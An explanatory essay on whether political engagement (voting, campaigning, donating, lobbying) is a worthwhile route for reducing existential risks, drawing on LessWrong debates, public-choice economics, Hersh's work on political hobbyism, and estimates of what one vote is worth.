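# Is politics a valid route for existential-risk causes?

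## The claim that politics is futile, and the reply

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Common examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war, large asteroids and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a national or global scale, whether or not it threatens extinction. People who want to reduce these risks can do direct work, which is technical research or work inside institutions that does not first need a political decision. They can also use politics to try to get governments to act, by voting, campaigning, giving money or lobbying. They have disagreed for years about whether politics is worth their time and money.

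An early version of the dispute took place on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, where Paul Crowley (writing as ciphergoth) posted *The mind-killer* on 2 May 2009. The title echoes *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, an essay by the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk. Yudkowsky compared political arguments to soldiers because people who have picked a side feel bound to support every argument on it. He advised writers to keep party politics out of their examples when the subject is science or reasoning. However, he also said that politics is an important area for individuals to apply their rationality to, and that he was not recommending an apolitical stance. His essay is about how people argue about politics and does not settle whether political action works.

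Crowley began by supposing that few readers would put humanity's chance of surviving the next hundred years above 95 percent, and that plenty might put it below 50, though one commenter put it at 99.999. He concluded that reducing existential risk must be the best contribution within reach for anyone who gives weight to future generations. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues against a premise of this kind because many actions can improve the long-term future by other means, so an exclusive focus on existential risk can lead to worse decisions. But the question about politics still arises for anyone who gives some weight to reducing existential risk.

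Crowley then wrote that almost anything a person can do about existential risk involves changing the decisions of public servants, businesses or large numbers of people, and that all of this leads into politics. This sense of politics is broad enough to include persuading a company to drop a dangerous product, which needs no election or new law. The people who answered him mostly had elections and government policy in mind.

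Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, doubted that more than a small percentage of people could make use of such discussions. He argued that very few people are in a position to cause political change, so the average person gains practically nothing by learning the truth about a political question. He thought the familiar arguments against voting applied here with more force, because finding out which policy is right takes more work than casting a ballot. In his view, people follow politics much as they follow sports or films, because it is fun, gives them something to talk about and a chance to show off, and helps them form communities. He saw "no true value" beyond these social goals, and he attributed most people's belief in the importance of their political knowledge to self-deception.

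Finney gave no data on political motives, though political scientists have studied them. The comparison with sport also would not settle whether politics is futile, because a person who goes to a rally to be with other people can still help to elect someone.

Another commenter replied that it matters very much how the government distributes its resources, and that governments are inefficient but people can improve them. Since politics determines where the resources go, the commenter argued, taking part in it could be a valid way to win support for reducing existential risk, and declaring a method "automatically invalid, no matter the circumstances" would not help the cause. This is the resource argument, that politics matters because it decides how governments use their money and legal powers. It concerns how much is at stake and does not address Finney's main point, which was about the odds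 that a given person changes anything.

One commenter in the thread agreed with Finney that politics was probably a poor use of the community's time. Anyone could see that criminalising marijuana was working badly, the commenter argued, yet groups with far more resources had campaigned against it mostly in vain. Another thought that political action has most effect on important questions that few people are already fighting over, and named existential risk as one. A commenter who accepted that most politics is entertainment argued for working directly on existential risks, because perhaps a few hundred people in the world were doing so seriously and one more careful researcher or donor could make a large difference.

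Another worry, which goes beyond Finney's, was that a campaign might win its law and the law might then make the risk worse. The commenter mattnewport listed alcohol prohibition, drug prohibition and banking rules meant to prevent bank failures, and claimed that none of them had made the harm they targeted less likely. Someone replied that these measures had passed through a political system that rewards the appearance of action, and that small groups of good thinkers had sometimes done better without it, as Louis Pasteur did with the germ theory of disease.

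### Three different claims

Much of the disagreement in the thread comes from running together three claims that need different evidence.

The futility claim is that political engagement never achieves anything for a cause. Finney came close to it when he called politics a waste of time. One clear success refutes the claim if the campaign caused that success, so a law that would have passed anyway doesn't count. No number of failures can prove the claim, because the next campaign may differ from all the earlier ones.

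Most of Finney's comment supports a more modest "typical-person claim", that an ordinary person's involvement in politics is not worth the time and money. Someone who believes this can accept that a few people change policy, so a campaign that succeeds because a senator led it or a billionaire paid for it is not a counterexample. Refuting the claim would require knowing the average return to ordinary participants, including everyone who worked on a losing campaign.

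The comparative claim is that political engagement can work but does less good than the best alternative use of the same time or money. Someone can think an evening of canvassing is worthwhile and still accept this claim, because an evening of research might be worth more. Evidence against it has to compare the two on one scale, such as the reduction in risk per dollar from the best political option and from the best direct work. Nobody in the 2009 thread offered such a figure. In *Can we dodge the mindkiller?* another LessWrong writer proposed a project to find out which political actions are feasible, what resources they need, and how much good they do relative to work on existential risk. Meanwhile, the writer avoided thinking about politics because they expected that the thoughts would probably never lead to action.

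### A worked example

Expected value and counterfactual effect are useful concepts for comparing these claims. The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added together. The counterfactual effect of an effort is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

Take an invented case. If a certain bill passes, it will lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by one basis point, which is one hundredth of one percentage point. The bill has a 32 percent chance of passing with a campaign behind it and a 30 percent chance without one. The expected reduction in risk is:

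- with the campaign, 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 0 = 0.32 basis points;
- without the campaign, 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.30 basis points.

The campaign's expected counterfactual effect is the difference, 0.02 basis points, or two chances in a million. A campaigner who took credit for the full 0.32 basis points would overstate the effect by a factor of sixteen.

The futility claim is false, because it requires the two probabilities of passage to be equal in every case, and here they differ. The comparative claim may still be true. If the same money would pay for laboratory research that lowers the risk by 0.05 basis points, the research would do two and a half times as much good as a campaign that works.

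The typical-person claim is harder to judge. If 10,000 volunteers share the campaign's effect equally, each accounts for two chances in ten billion of preventing extinction, which fits Finney's phrase "practically zero". But even a very small influence can matter when the stakes are large enough. Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, and two ten-billionths of eight billion is 1.6 lives, a good result for a few evenings' work. This result depends heavily on the assumed two percentage points, the number a real campaigner would find hardest to estimate. If the campaign moved the odds by a thousandth of that, each volunteer's share would fall to 0.0016 lives, and if the bill increased the risk, the share would be negative.

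### Routes into politics

Finney wrote mainly about voting and forming political opinions, and his doubts apply more to some kinds of political engagement than to others. Voting takes little effort, and its value depends on the small chance that one vote decides the result. A good campaigner can affect many votes by persuading other voters. Lobbyists try to persuade officials or legislators on policy, and may need to reach only a few dozen people. Standing for office takes up a large part of a person's life and often ends in defeat, but the winners vote on laws. Government officials and legislators' aides don't have to win an election themselves, and an aide who drafts a bill is one of the few people Finney thought could cause change. People can, to some extent, choose to become one of those few.

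Political donations in US elections take two main legal forms. A direct contribution goes to a candidate's campaign, which decides how to spend it, and the law limits its size. Donors can also give to a super PAC (political action committee), which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, for example on advertisements for or against a candidate, but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A campaign that relies on direct contributions therefore needs many donors, while a super PAC can run on a few very large cheques. But the candidate who benefits has no say in what the super PAC's advertisements contain.

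### The argument in 2026

Seventeen years after Crowley's post, Kuperman took up the question on the same site in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). The title is a reply to Yudkowsky's essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which called for strict, globally enforced regulation of AI development as the best and perhaps only chance of preventing extinction. Kuperman is less confident than Yudkowsky that AI will cause extinction, but argues that readers who agree with Yudkowsky need to explain how such rules could come about without a political movement that supports them.

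Kuperman thought many of those readers expect politicians to come round on their own after a shocking display of what AI can do, visible job losses, or a gradual shift in public opinion. Kuperman disagreed, citing Congress's record on three other issues. By Kuperman's account, majorities of Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but it remains illegal under federal law. A plurality has favoured ending the embargo on Cuba since 1999, but the embargo, which began in 1960, is still in place after a lull under President Obama. Asbestos-linked illness kills thousands of Americans each year, yet Congress waited until 2016 to give the Environmental Protection Agency full authority over the material, and the agency banned chrysotile asbestos only in 2024. Kuperman concluded that Congress does not reliably pass even popular legislation unless the issue seriously threatens its members'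 re-election.

The examples are of uneven quality. Kuperman had no polling on asbestos, and Congress did eventually act on it. Marijuana is a curious choice, because the commenter in 2009 had used it to argue that campaigning is a waste of effort. That argument now looks weaker in one respect, since voters in Colorado and Washington State legalised recreational use by ballot measure in 2012. At the federal level, Kuperman's cases are reasonable evidence that popularity alone is not enough, but not that electoral pressure would have been enough. For that, Kuperman would need a case in which legislators changed their votes because they feared for their seats.

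Kuperman expected AI to be a harder issue than these. Leading researchers disagree about how dangerous it is, while politicians know less about it and hear from the companies' lobbyists. Politicians' own jobs are also safer from automation than almost anyone's, because an AI system cannot legally run for office. Opponents of regulation have decided that elections are worth their money and will spend it whatever advocates of AI safety do, so if those advocates stay out, only their opponents will be spending.

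Kuperman's remedy was to replace politicians as well as persuade them, and the post ends with a link to a site promoting Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, for president. One commenter objected with a numerical example. Suppose plan A creates a 10 percent chance that an ordinary president, from either party, accepts a treaty against superintelligent AI, while plan B creates a 1 percent chance of electing a president who is already committed and changes nobody else's mind. The commenter would not choose plan B. Kuperman replied that the plans are compatible, and that plan A is not credible without at least the media coverage plan B would bring, because politicians will not care until they can see that voters do.

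If both plans could run at full strength, the chance of a treaty would be 10.9 percent (1 percent plus a tenth of the remaining 99). But the same dollar cannot pay for both. Plan B is worth funding ahead of plan A only if the coverage raises plan A's chances enough, and Kuperman gave no estimate of that. Both sides accept that politics can work but disagree about which political effort does more good.

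A different commenter was unsure who the post was arguing against, since people on the site had already urged readers to support particular candidates, including Moskovitz, the New York legislator Alex Bores and the California state senator Scott Wiener. Organisations such as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were also trying to influence policy, and individuals had sent comments on the White House's AI plan. Kuperman answered that the post was aimed at an attitude encountered on the site in the past, that political engagement is too difficult to model and ultimately pointless. An August 2025 post that links to *Politics is the Mind-Killer* gives this complaint some support. It is titled *Politics is an EA blindspot*, where EA stands for effective altruism, the movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Still, the commenter's list is good evidence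 that by 2026 many people worried about AI no longer acted as if politics were futile, though it doesn't show whether their efforts were worthwhile. *Can we dodge the mindkiller?* describes politics as too difficult to model, which is different from concluding that it fails. Someone with that view might change course after seeing a credible estimate of what particular campaigns achieve.

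## The view that political interest is mainly social

Finney's remark that people follow politics as they follow sport has a long history in economics and political science. On this social view, people engage in politics mainly for entertainment, belonging and status. Some of the groundwork came from economists studying the narrower question of why voters know so little about what they vote on.

### Why voters have little reason to be right

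The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard answer in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Learning about policy takes time, and it brings a voter a better government only if that voter's ballot decides the election. Suppose, for illustration, that the better candidate's victory is worth $10,000 to a voter, the chance of deciding the result is one in ten million, and studying would certainly turn a wrong vote into a right one. The expected gain from studying is $10,000 divided by ten million, or a tenth of a cent. Economists call the result rational ignorance, because the voter has a good reason to stay uninformed. This calculation counts only the voter's own gain. To someone who cares about everybody the election affects, the better candidate's victory would be worth far more than $10,000.

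Downs's reasoning explains why people don't learn much about policy, but not why millions of them vote anyway or why some read about politics for hours a day. The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky offered an explanation in *Democracy and Decision* (1993), now known as expressive voting. A shopper gets the coat they pick, but a voter gets whatever policy the majority picked. Whatever the result, the voter gets the satisfaction of expressing support. Say a foreign-aid programme would cost a voter $1,000 in tax, and voting for it gives a warm feeling worth $2. With the same one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result, the expected cost of a yes vote is a hundredth of a cent, far less than the feeling is worth. The same person might well refuse to write a cheque for $1,000. Brennan and Lomasky compared voting to cheering at a football match, which fans do without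 expecting to change the score. Such voters might support an expensive precaution against extinction, but they might be equally content with a measure that sounds protective and does nothing.

The economist Bryan Caplan went further in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), arguing that voters' errors tend to run in the same direction because a comforting false belief about policy has almost no personal consequences for the believer. If uninformed voters guessed at random, their mistakes would cancel out. In an electorate of 10,000 with 9,000 uninformed voters, the 9,000 would split about evenly and the 1,000 informed voters would decide the result. But if 60 percent of the uninformed voters favour the worse option, it wins by 5,400 votes to 4,600, even if every informed voter opposes it. His main evidence came from comparing the public's answers with those of professional economists on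 questions such as trade and jobs, adjusting for differences such as income and ideology. That method relies on experts broadly agreeing, so it would be hard to repeat on the danger from advanced AI.

Caplan claims some credit for changing the mind of Robin Hanson, his colleague at George Mason University. According to Caplan's post for Econlib (2009), Hanson arrived insisting on explanations of politics "without fools" and gave them up after a couple of years of argument. Hanson's best-known statement of his later view, *Politics isn’t about Policy* (2008), opens with a list of similar claims, such as "Food isn't about Nutrition". He explained that in each case people commonly attribute most of the behaviour to one function when another drives it more. His first political example was high-school students, who eagerly elect class presidents with little idea of what policies a class president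 could influence. Hanson thought such elections were about which groups in the school have higher status, and that national politics worked in much the same way.

A writer at Econlib thought that Hanson exaggerated. The school example is a weak guide to national elections, since a class president controls almost nothing and voters have little except status to vote about. Hanson's observation about politicians, which Caplan quotes in the 2009 post, is more useful here. Hanson wrote that politicians mainly want credit for appearing to do what voters embrace, and that changing appearances is usually easier than doing something everyone likes. Existential risk gives politicians unusual room to rely on appearances, because after a year without a catastrophe, voters can't tell whether a law prevented one or was useless.

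### Political hobbyism

Eitan Hersh, a political scientist at Tufts University, has tried to measure how people spend their political time. In an academic paper, he defined political hobbyism as participation for self-gratification rather than out of civic duty or self-interest. He counts himself among the hobbyists. In Boston Review, he described evenings on the couch, folding laundry while he refreshed Twitter and watched clips of congressional hearings, and contrasted them with the work of volunteers who go door to door to win votes.

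In 2018 Hersh asked a representative sample of Americans to estimate how long they spend on politics of any kind in a typical day. Publishers Weekly's 2019 review of his book, *Politics Is for Power*, gives the sample size as 1,000. A third of respondents said two hours or more. Of those, four in five said they spent none of that time on what Hersh counts as real political work, such as volunteering, as opposed to following the news, using social media or complaining to friends. Hersh also reported that college-educated people gave less than 2 percent of their political time to volunteering in political organisations, which is under two and a half minutes for someone who spends two hours a day on politics. They spent 41 percent on news, 26 percent on discussion and debate, and 21 percent on thinking alone about politics.

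These figures are self-reported and probably too favorable to the respondents. Hersh has compared people's claims about voting with public records, and he said in an interview for Hidden Brain's *Passion Isn’t Enough* that sometimes almost half of confirmed non-voters claim to have voted. College-educated people who follow the news were especially likely to do so. If people exaggerate their volunteering too, the true share is even lower. Some of Hersh's finer comparisons are based on small groups. He reported that 66 percent of those who spent two hours a day on politics and did some volunteering were women, but that group has only about 67 members in a sample of 1,000, so the margin of error is roughly eleven percentage points.

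A newer and larger survey also found that few people work on campaigns. For *How Americans Are Engaged With News, Politics, Religion and Civic Life*, Shearer, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,393 adults between July and December 2025 and sorted them into four groups by 19 measures of participation. "Spectators" (31 percent of adults) follow the news about as closely as the most active group, "Mobilizers" (9 percent), but do much less in politics or civic life. About two-thirds of Mobilizers had contacted an elected representative in the previous year, but only 21 percent had volunteered for a campaign, even though that year included a presidential election for most respondents. Mobilizers who volunteered for a campaign were therefore about 2 percent of all adults.

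Hersh argues that hobbyism draws well-meaning people away from organised work, but the 2025 survey gives some reason to doubt this. Shearer and colleagues found that Mobilizers, the most active group, were also the most interested in politics, with 58 percent extremely or very interested, compared with 28 percent of Spectators. Following politics may lead some people into organised work and give others a substitute for it.

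### Politics and clear thinking

In *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, Yudkowsky worried that a political example can spoil an argument about something else. One example he criticized is a standard problem in AI research on logic, which asks whether Richard Nixon was a pacifist, given that all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A Republican reader may be too annoyed by the example to think about the logic. Yudkowsky advised writers whose point is about politics to use Louis XVI and the French Revolution instead. He called politics a terrible subject for learning or discussing rationality unless everyone in the discussion is already rational.

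People who defend every argument on their own side reason badly, but their loyalty may help them win an election. Caplan makes a similar complaint in a post for Econlib (2016), where he writes that he would loathe politics even if he thought current policies were the pinnacle of wisdom, because he hates how people think about it. Someone could share his distaste and still believe that a particular donation would get a good law passed.

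Bad reasoning does matter when campaigners choose what to campaign for. If they treat criticism of their bill as disloyalty, they will be slow to notice that the bill might increase the risk, and if it does, the better they are at campaigning, the more harm they will do. This is a reason to keep consulting critics, or to settle the policy before recruiting supporters.

### From motives to effects

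Even if Hanson and Hersh are right about why most people take part in politics, someone who attends a rally for the company can still help to elect a candidate, and people who work at politics deliberately may do much more. Hanson says that other functions drive political behaviour more than policy does, which leaves some of it to policy. He also wrote a post, *‘About’ Isn’t About You*, to complain that readers took such claims as personal accusations. The claims describe behaviour in general, and a person who chose a campaign after a month of research may be an exception.

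Social motives can also produce good work. Hersh describes two kinds of Democrat in the big American cities of the 1950s. Middle-class professionals formed clubs that attracted people who enjoyed debate. Members argued about national issues late into the night, and the clubs had trouble keeping active volunteers for more than a year or two. The party regulars organised working-class districts and knew their neighbours. They had a social motive too, because they wanted recognition for delivering votes, and the party esteemed people who got results. A group that wants to reduce existential risk can choose whether to reward results or debate.

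Hersh's favourite cases are ordinary people who worked deliberately. One is Naakh, an elderly immigrant from Ukraine in the Brighton district of Boston. When the welfare reform of the 1990s threatened to take food stamps and disability benefits from legal immigrants, he and his wife trained their neighbours for the citizenship test. About 300 of them became citizens within a couple of years. Naakh later used his position in local politics, and someone told Hersh that he controlled a thousand votes. That figure is hearsay, but the 300 new citizens show what two people with a specific aim can do in a few years.

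Evidence on whole movements is weaker. Washington Monthly's review of Hersh's book (2020) credited people who canvassed and phoned voters after Donald Trump's election in 2016 with contributing to large shifts of power, including the election of a diverse class of new House members. However, the president's party usually loses House seats in midterms, so some of the shift would probably have happened anyway. Hersh cites the right-to-life and gun-rights movements as recent successes built on local chapters, but he does not compare them with movements that had local chapters and lost.

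If few people do deliberate political work, such as knocking on doors or learning how a committee works, the next person to do it may achieve more than the next person to post an opinion. This does not hold for publicity, which many hobbyists already provide. It may not hold for lobbying either, because companies pay professionals to lobby, and surveys of how citizens spend their free time don't include that work.

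The social view does not particularly support the claim that other work does more good. Hanson's list includes "Charity isn't about Helping" and "Research isn't about Progress". Anyone who dismisses politics because its participants seek status would have to dismiss donations and laboratory research for the same reason. Preferring research requires evidence that social motives distort it less, or that it does more good despite them.

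### Mistakes to expect

The social view is more useful as a warning. If people choose political activities for company and excitement, they will neglect dull contests where their help matters more. Hersh gives the example of Massachusetts, where turnout was very high in the 2008 presidential election although everyone knew that Barack Obama would carry the state. Fourteen months later, a close special election there decided whether the Democrats would keep the sixtieth Senate seat they needed to overcome filibusters. Turnout dropped steeply, most of all in strongly Democratic areas, and the Republican won. Turnout nearly always falls in special elections, and some Democrats may have stayed home because they disliked the candidate, so boredom explains only part of the drop.

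His story about students at Tufts is a cleaner comparison, though much smaller. Before the 2018 election, the campus Democrats never got more than seven students to drive an hour to New Hampshire to canvass. When they offered a trip to Manchester to meet the presidential candidate Pete Buttigieg and take a selfie with him, they could not find enough cars. Donors who worry about existential risk could make the same mistake by giving to a candidate everyone in their circle is discussing, without asking how close the race is or what the candidate would do differently in office.

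Another likely mistake is overrating one's own influence, which Finney attributed to self-deception. Gallup (2026) found Americans evenly divided on whether ordinary citizens have considerable power to create change or very little, but the question was about citizens in general. Someone who thinks ordinary citizens have little power may still think highly of their own influence. Underrating one's influence is also a mistake. About a third of the adults in the same study had wanted to volunteer to improve their communities but had not done so.

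Campaigners may also count attention as success. Hersh believes that treating politics as a sport encourages politicians to grandstand in the hope that a video of them will spread. Farrer (2022), in *Political Communication as a Tragedy of the Commons*, argues that many organisations compete for the same limited public attention, which gives each an incentive to send too many messages. A campaign against an existential risk can therefore collect millions of views without changing a legislator's vote. Kuperman's case for running a presidential candidate depended partly on media coverage, which may well be a necessary step. But a campaign that relies on coverage should be able to name the officials it expects to persuade, and check later whether it persuaded them.

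### Pulling the rope sideways

Hanson does not conclude that people should give up on policy. In *Policy Tug-O-War* (2007) he asks readers to imagine all possible policies as a space with thousands or millions of dimensions. Most political argument is about a few of them, such as the level of taxation or regulation. Hanson cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single dimension explains 85 percent of the variation in votes in the US Congress. He compares these dimensions to ropes in a tug-of-war. People show loyalty to their side by pulling on them, and one more person pulling makes little difference.

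Hanson thinks someone who wants better policy should pull the rope sideways, by proposing a change that leaves the disputed quantity alone. A person with no position on the size of the military budget might argue for more navy and less army. In *To Oppose Polarization, Tug Sideways*, written twelve years later, he adds the example of replacing prison with fines without taking a position on whether punishment should be harsher. He expects few people to resist such proposals. He also expects few people to have considered them, so he thinks the chance of finding a real improvement is better than on a question where millions already have opinions.

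Hanson's advice is for people who are secure enough in their position to say what they like and can find a relevant audience. Loyalists on both sides will suspect them of secretly helping the enemy, and Hanson admits that sideways proposals find it harder to gain support or attention. The phrase later became, according to *Pulling the Rope Sideways*, "a sort of inspiring slogan" for changing policy. In the 2009 thread on *The mind-killer*, a commenter who thought politics a poor use of the community's time made an exception for new ideas of this kind. The example given was futarchy, Hanson's proposal to let betting markets decide which policies would best achieve goals that voters have chosen. The commenter liked the idea but thought its scale would make it very hard to implement.

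Hanson's advice to pull sideways partly fits existential risk. No party favours asteroid impacts or engineered plagues, and many useful measures avoid the usual disputes. Moving money within a fixed health budget towards detecting new viruses is a sideways pull, and so is storing a nuclear arsenal more safely without changing its size. A law that imposes new duties on AI companies is harder to present that way. Hanson gives "more versus less regulation" as an example of a dimension that people already fight over, so many legislators will see the bill as part of that fight, whatever its supporters intend.

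Hanson's expectation that few will resist is also too optimistic when a proposal costs someone money. A company that would have to pay for safety tests has a reason to oppose them even if neither party cares. The lack of attention that protects a sideways proposal can also leave it without supporters. If Kuperman is right that Congress acts reliably only when an issue threatens its members' seats, a proposal that no voter has heard of needs an unusually committed legislator or a place in a larger bill that will pass anyway. Publicity would bring more support but might also associate the proposal with one party. This is a particular risk for AI policy now that donors on both sides are spending money on elections.

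## What governments allocate, and what one vote is worth

The commenter who answered Finney in 2009 made the resource argument in a few sentences. It is easier to test as three steps:

1. Governments control very large budgets and can make rules that everyone in their territory must obey.
2. Elections and other political decisions affect how governments use the money and the rules.
3. A small chance of changing one of those decisions can therefore be worth a lot.

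The US federal government spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. Spending on catastrophic risks is tiny by comparison. Carl Shulman, who researches existential risk, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley put US spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019, or 0.07 percent of that year's federal budget. Writing in 2023, they put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year, which is less than the federal government now spends in seven and a half minutes. That estimate soon became outdated, as the British government alone announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023.

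Governments can also do things that no donor can pay for. A foundation can buy better air filters for one laboratory, but only a government can require every laboratory to install them, or sign a treaty that limits nuclear warheads.

None of this answers Finney's doubt about how much one more person can change. The philosopher Julia Maskivker argues that citizens have a duty to vote well because governments are so influential. Brennan and Freiman (2025), in *There Is No Institutional Duty to Vote*, reply with an example about two planned houses. (This is the philosopher Jason Brennan, not the economist Geoffrey Brennan, who wrote about expressive voting.) A house for a family of eight already has more than enough volunteers, while a house for a family of four won't get built without one more. A volunteer should help with the smaller house, even though the larger one will do more good.

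### Why governments should spend more

Shulman and Thornley asked whether governments should spend more on catastrophic risks even if people in the far future count for nothing. They used the kind of cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they put the probability over the next hundred years at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade. That gives an American about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

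They then listed measures the US government could pay for. These include prototype vaccines for the viral families most likely to cause pandemics, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They also wanted the government to take its land-based nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert. They expected the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, or ten basis points. The benefit works out as follows:

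- A catastrophe of this size would kill at least five people in nine, so the package would save 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
- The lowest value the Department of Transportation uses for saving a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7 percent a year, as if the whole benefit arrived at the end of the decade, reduces it to $646 billion.

About $510 billion of this would go to Americans already alive, so the package's benefits exceed its cost even without counting people born later or living abroad. Shulman and Thornley considered a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more reasonable. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

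The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They defended it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and claimed that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This restates the estimate without giving evidence for it. On their most cautious values, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, which does not leave much room for error. On the department's main value and a 3 percent discount rate, it breaks even at 0.025 points. To achieve the full 0.1-point reduction, the package would have to remove about one-eighteenth of the decade's total risk on Ord's figures, or about one-eighth of the remaining risk if AI poses no danger.

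Shulman and Thornley also argued that voters would throw out a government that put the existence of future generations above everything else, because it would have to impose heavy costs on living people for very small reductions in risk. Under cost-benefit analysis, people would pay only about as much as the protection is worth to them. Shulman and Thornley expected this approach to lower existential risk by almost as much as putting future generations first, because many of the best measures for saving people alive today are also the best for preventing extinction. The main exception is refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, which would save hardly anyone now living.

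These arguments concern what governments should do, but a citizen still has to get them to do it. Shulman and Thornley acknowledged that politicians have little incentive to act on risks that voters rarely think about. They still thought that people who campaign for such a policy have a good chance of succeeding, though they did not estimate the probability.

### The chance of deciding an election

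A single ballot is the weakest political act, so it is a hard test for the resource argument. Shulman's *Politics as Charity* (2010), a LessWrong post, begins with a calculation like Downs's. Jane, who loves imported cheese, can vote against a tariff that would cost her $20,000. Her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election, so voting is worth two cents to her.

As with Downs's voter, the answer changes if she cares about other people. Suppose the tariff would cost each of a million households $20,000. The total is $20 billion, and a one-in-a-million chance of preventing that loss is worth $20,000. Shulman quoted the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who calculated the public benefit of his own 2008 vote as $10,000 by multiplying a trillion dollars by a chance of 1 in 100 million. Schwitzgebel called the calculation "incredibly problematic" and did not endorse it. Both the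 dollar figure and the probability need checking.

The best-known estimates of the chance that one vote decides a US presidential election come from *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009). Using state-by-state forecasts from a week before the 2008 election, the paper put the chance at 1 in 60 million for the average voter and about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. To decide the election, a vote has to break a tie in its own state, and that state's electoral votes have to decide the national result.

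Estimates for the best states vary with the election and the method. The Monkey Cage's *Why it can be rational to vote* (2018) gives 1 in a million as the upper limit for a battleground state. Shulman preferred 1 in 25 million for a donor who waits for a close election but must give before the final polls. The differences between states are far larger. Brennan and Freiman cite 1 in 240 trillion for a voter in Washington, DC, in 2020, because the city votes overwhelmingly for one party.

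Brennan had earlier reached a very different answer for a competitive national election. According to Barnett's *Utilitarianism and Voting*, Brennan assumed that one candidate was worth $33 billion more to society than the other and still valued a vote at $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰, which is effectively zero. His model treats each voter as a slightly weighted coin that lands for the leading candidate, say, exactly 50.5 percent of the time. With more than a hundred million such coins, the leader's share will almost certainly fall within 0.02 percentage points of 50.5, so a tie practically never happens. The mistake is to treat the 50.5 as known. Polls are often off by a few points, and a candidate polling at 50.5 percent may well end up with 49.

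Ord found a lower bound on the probability of a tie without using a detailed model. In an election with two candidates and n voters, let p be the underdog's chance of winning. Ord assumed that the distribution of possible results has a single peak, with results becoming less likely the further they are from it. The peak can be on only one side of the halfway mark. On the other side, results never become less likely as they approach a tie, so the tie is at least as likely as any of them. That side covers about n/2 possible results with a total probability of at least p. The tie's probability is therefore at least their average, which is p divided by n/2, or 2p/n.

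In an election with n voters, one vote has at least a 1 in n chance of deciding the result if the candidates are equally likely to win. That minimum falls to 1 in 5n if the underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning, and to 1 in 50n if the underdog has a 1 percent chance. The 1 in n baseline is useful because the benefits of good government also grow with the population. In a country where everyone votes, a 1 in n chance of giving n people $100 each is worth $100. Barnett uses slightly stronger assumptions to show that the chance is often above 1 in n. Using Brennan's own figure of $33 billion and the 2004 turnout, Barnett values a vote at $187.

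Ord's floor applies to simple majority elections. It doesn't make a presidential vote worth much in Washington, DC, or California, where the underdog has almost no chance. If California came down to a single vote, the Republicans would almost certainly have won the rest of the country easily, so California's electoral votes would not matter.

An extra vote can matter even when courts and recounts settle a very close election, because it can change the chance of winning the recount. This answers the objection that no single vote ever decides an election. Suppose a lead of 1,000 votes always survives, a deficit of 1,000 always loses, and the chance of winning rises evenly in between. One more vote then adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of victory at each of 2,000 possible margins, rather than deciding the election only at an exact tie. The smaller effect and the larger number of margins cancel out,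 so the estimate stays the same.

### What the winner changes

The most widely read version of the calculation is Wiblin's *How Much Does a Vote Matter?*, published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Wiblin multiplies $17.6 trillion of federal spending over four years by a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election and gets $1.76 million. At the 2025 rate of spending, the answer would be $2.8 million. For the voter in Washington, DC, it would be about 12 cents.

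The $2.8 million is the voter's expected share of the whole budget, most of which will be the same whoever wins. Roughly three-quarters of federal spending goes on interest and on programmes such as Social Security that continue without an annual vote. 80,000 Hours' *Does your vote matter?* (2024) counts only the discretionary part, which Congress sets each year, and arrives at $640,000. Even that overstates the vote's counterfactual effect, because both parties would spend much of the discretionary money the same way. *How important is getting out the vote* assumes the better candidate would make the entire budget 10 percent better, which seems very generous.

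A commenter on Shulman's post argued that the winner changes almost nothing, because politicians come and go while career officials stay and can make life miserable for anyone who tries to overrule them. Ronald Reagan campaigned on shrinking the federal bureaucracy but couldn't even close the two departments his predecessor had just created. Wiblin's examples show that the winner can matter and that officials don't always prevail. President George W. Bush started an HIV treatment programme for poor countries that probably prevented several million deaths, and Wiblin doubts it would have existed without him. The Trump administration shut down the US Agency for International Development within six months of taking office in 2025.

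The evidence on American states is better. Dynes and Holbein (2019), in *Noisy Retrospection*, compared states under Democratic and Republican control on dozens of measures, including the economy, crime and schools, and found no clear difference after two to four years. Grossmann, in *Do Democrats and Republicans get different results?*, adds that parties do change policies, even if neither party gets better results. A state's economy depends on many things besides its governor. A decision to fund vaccine research or sign a treaty is closer to the policies that parties do change, but no study of state governments can measure the effect of such a decision on existential risk.

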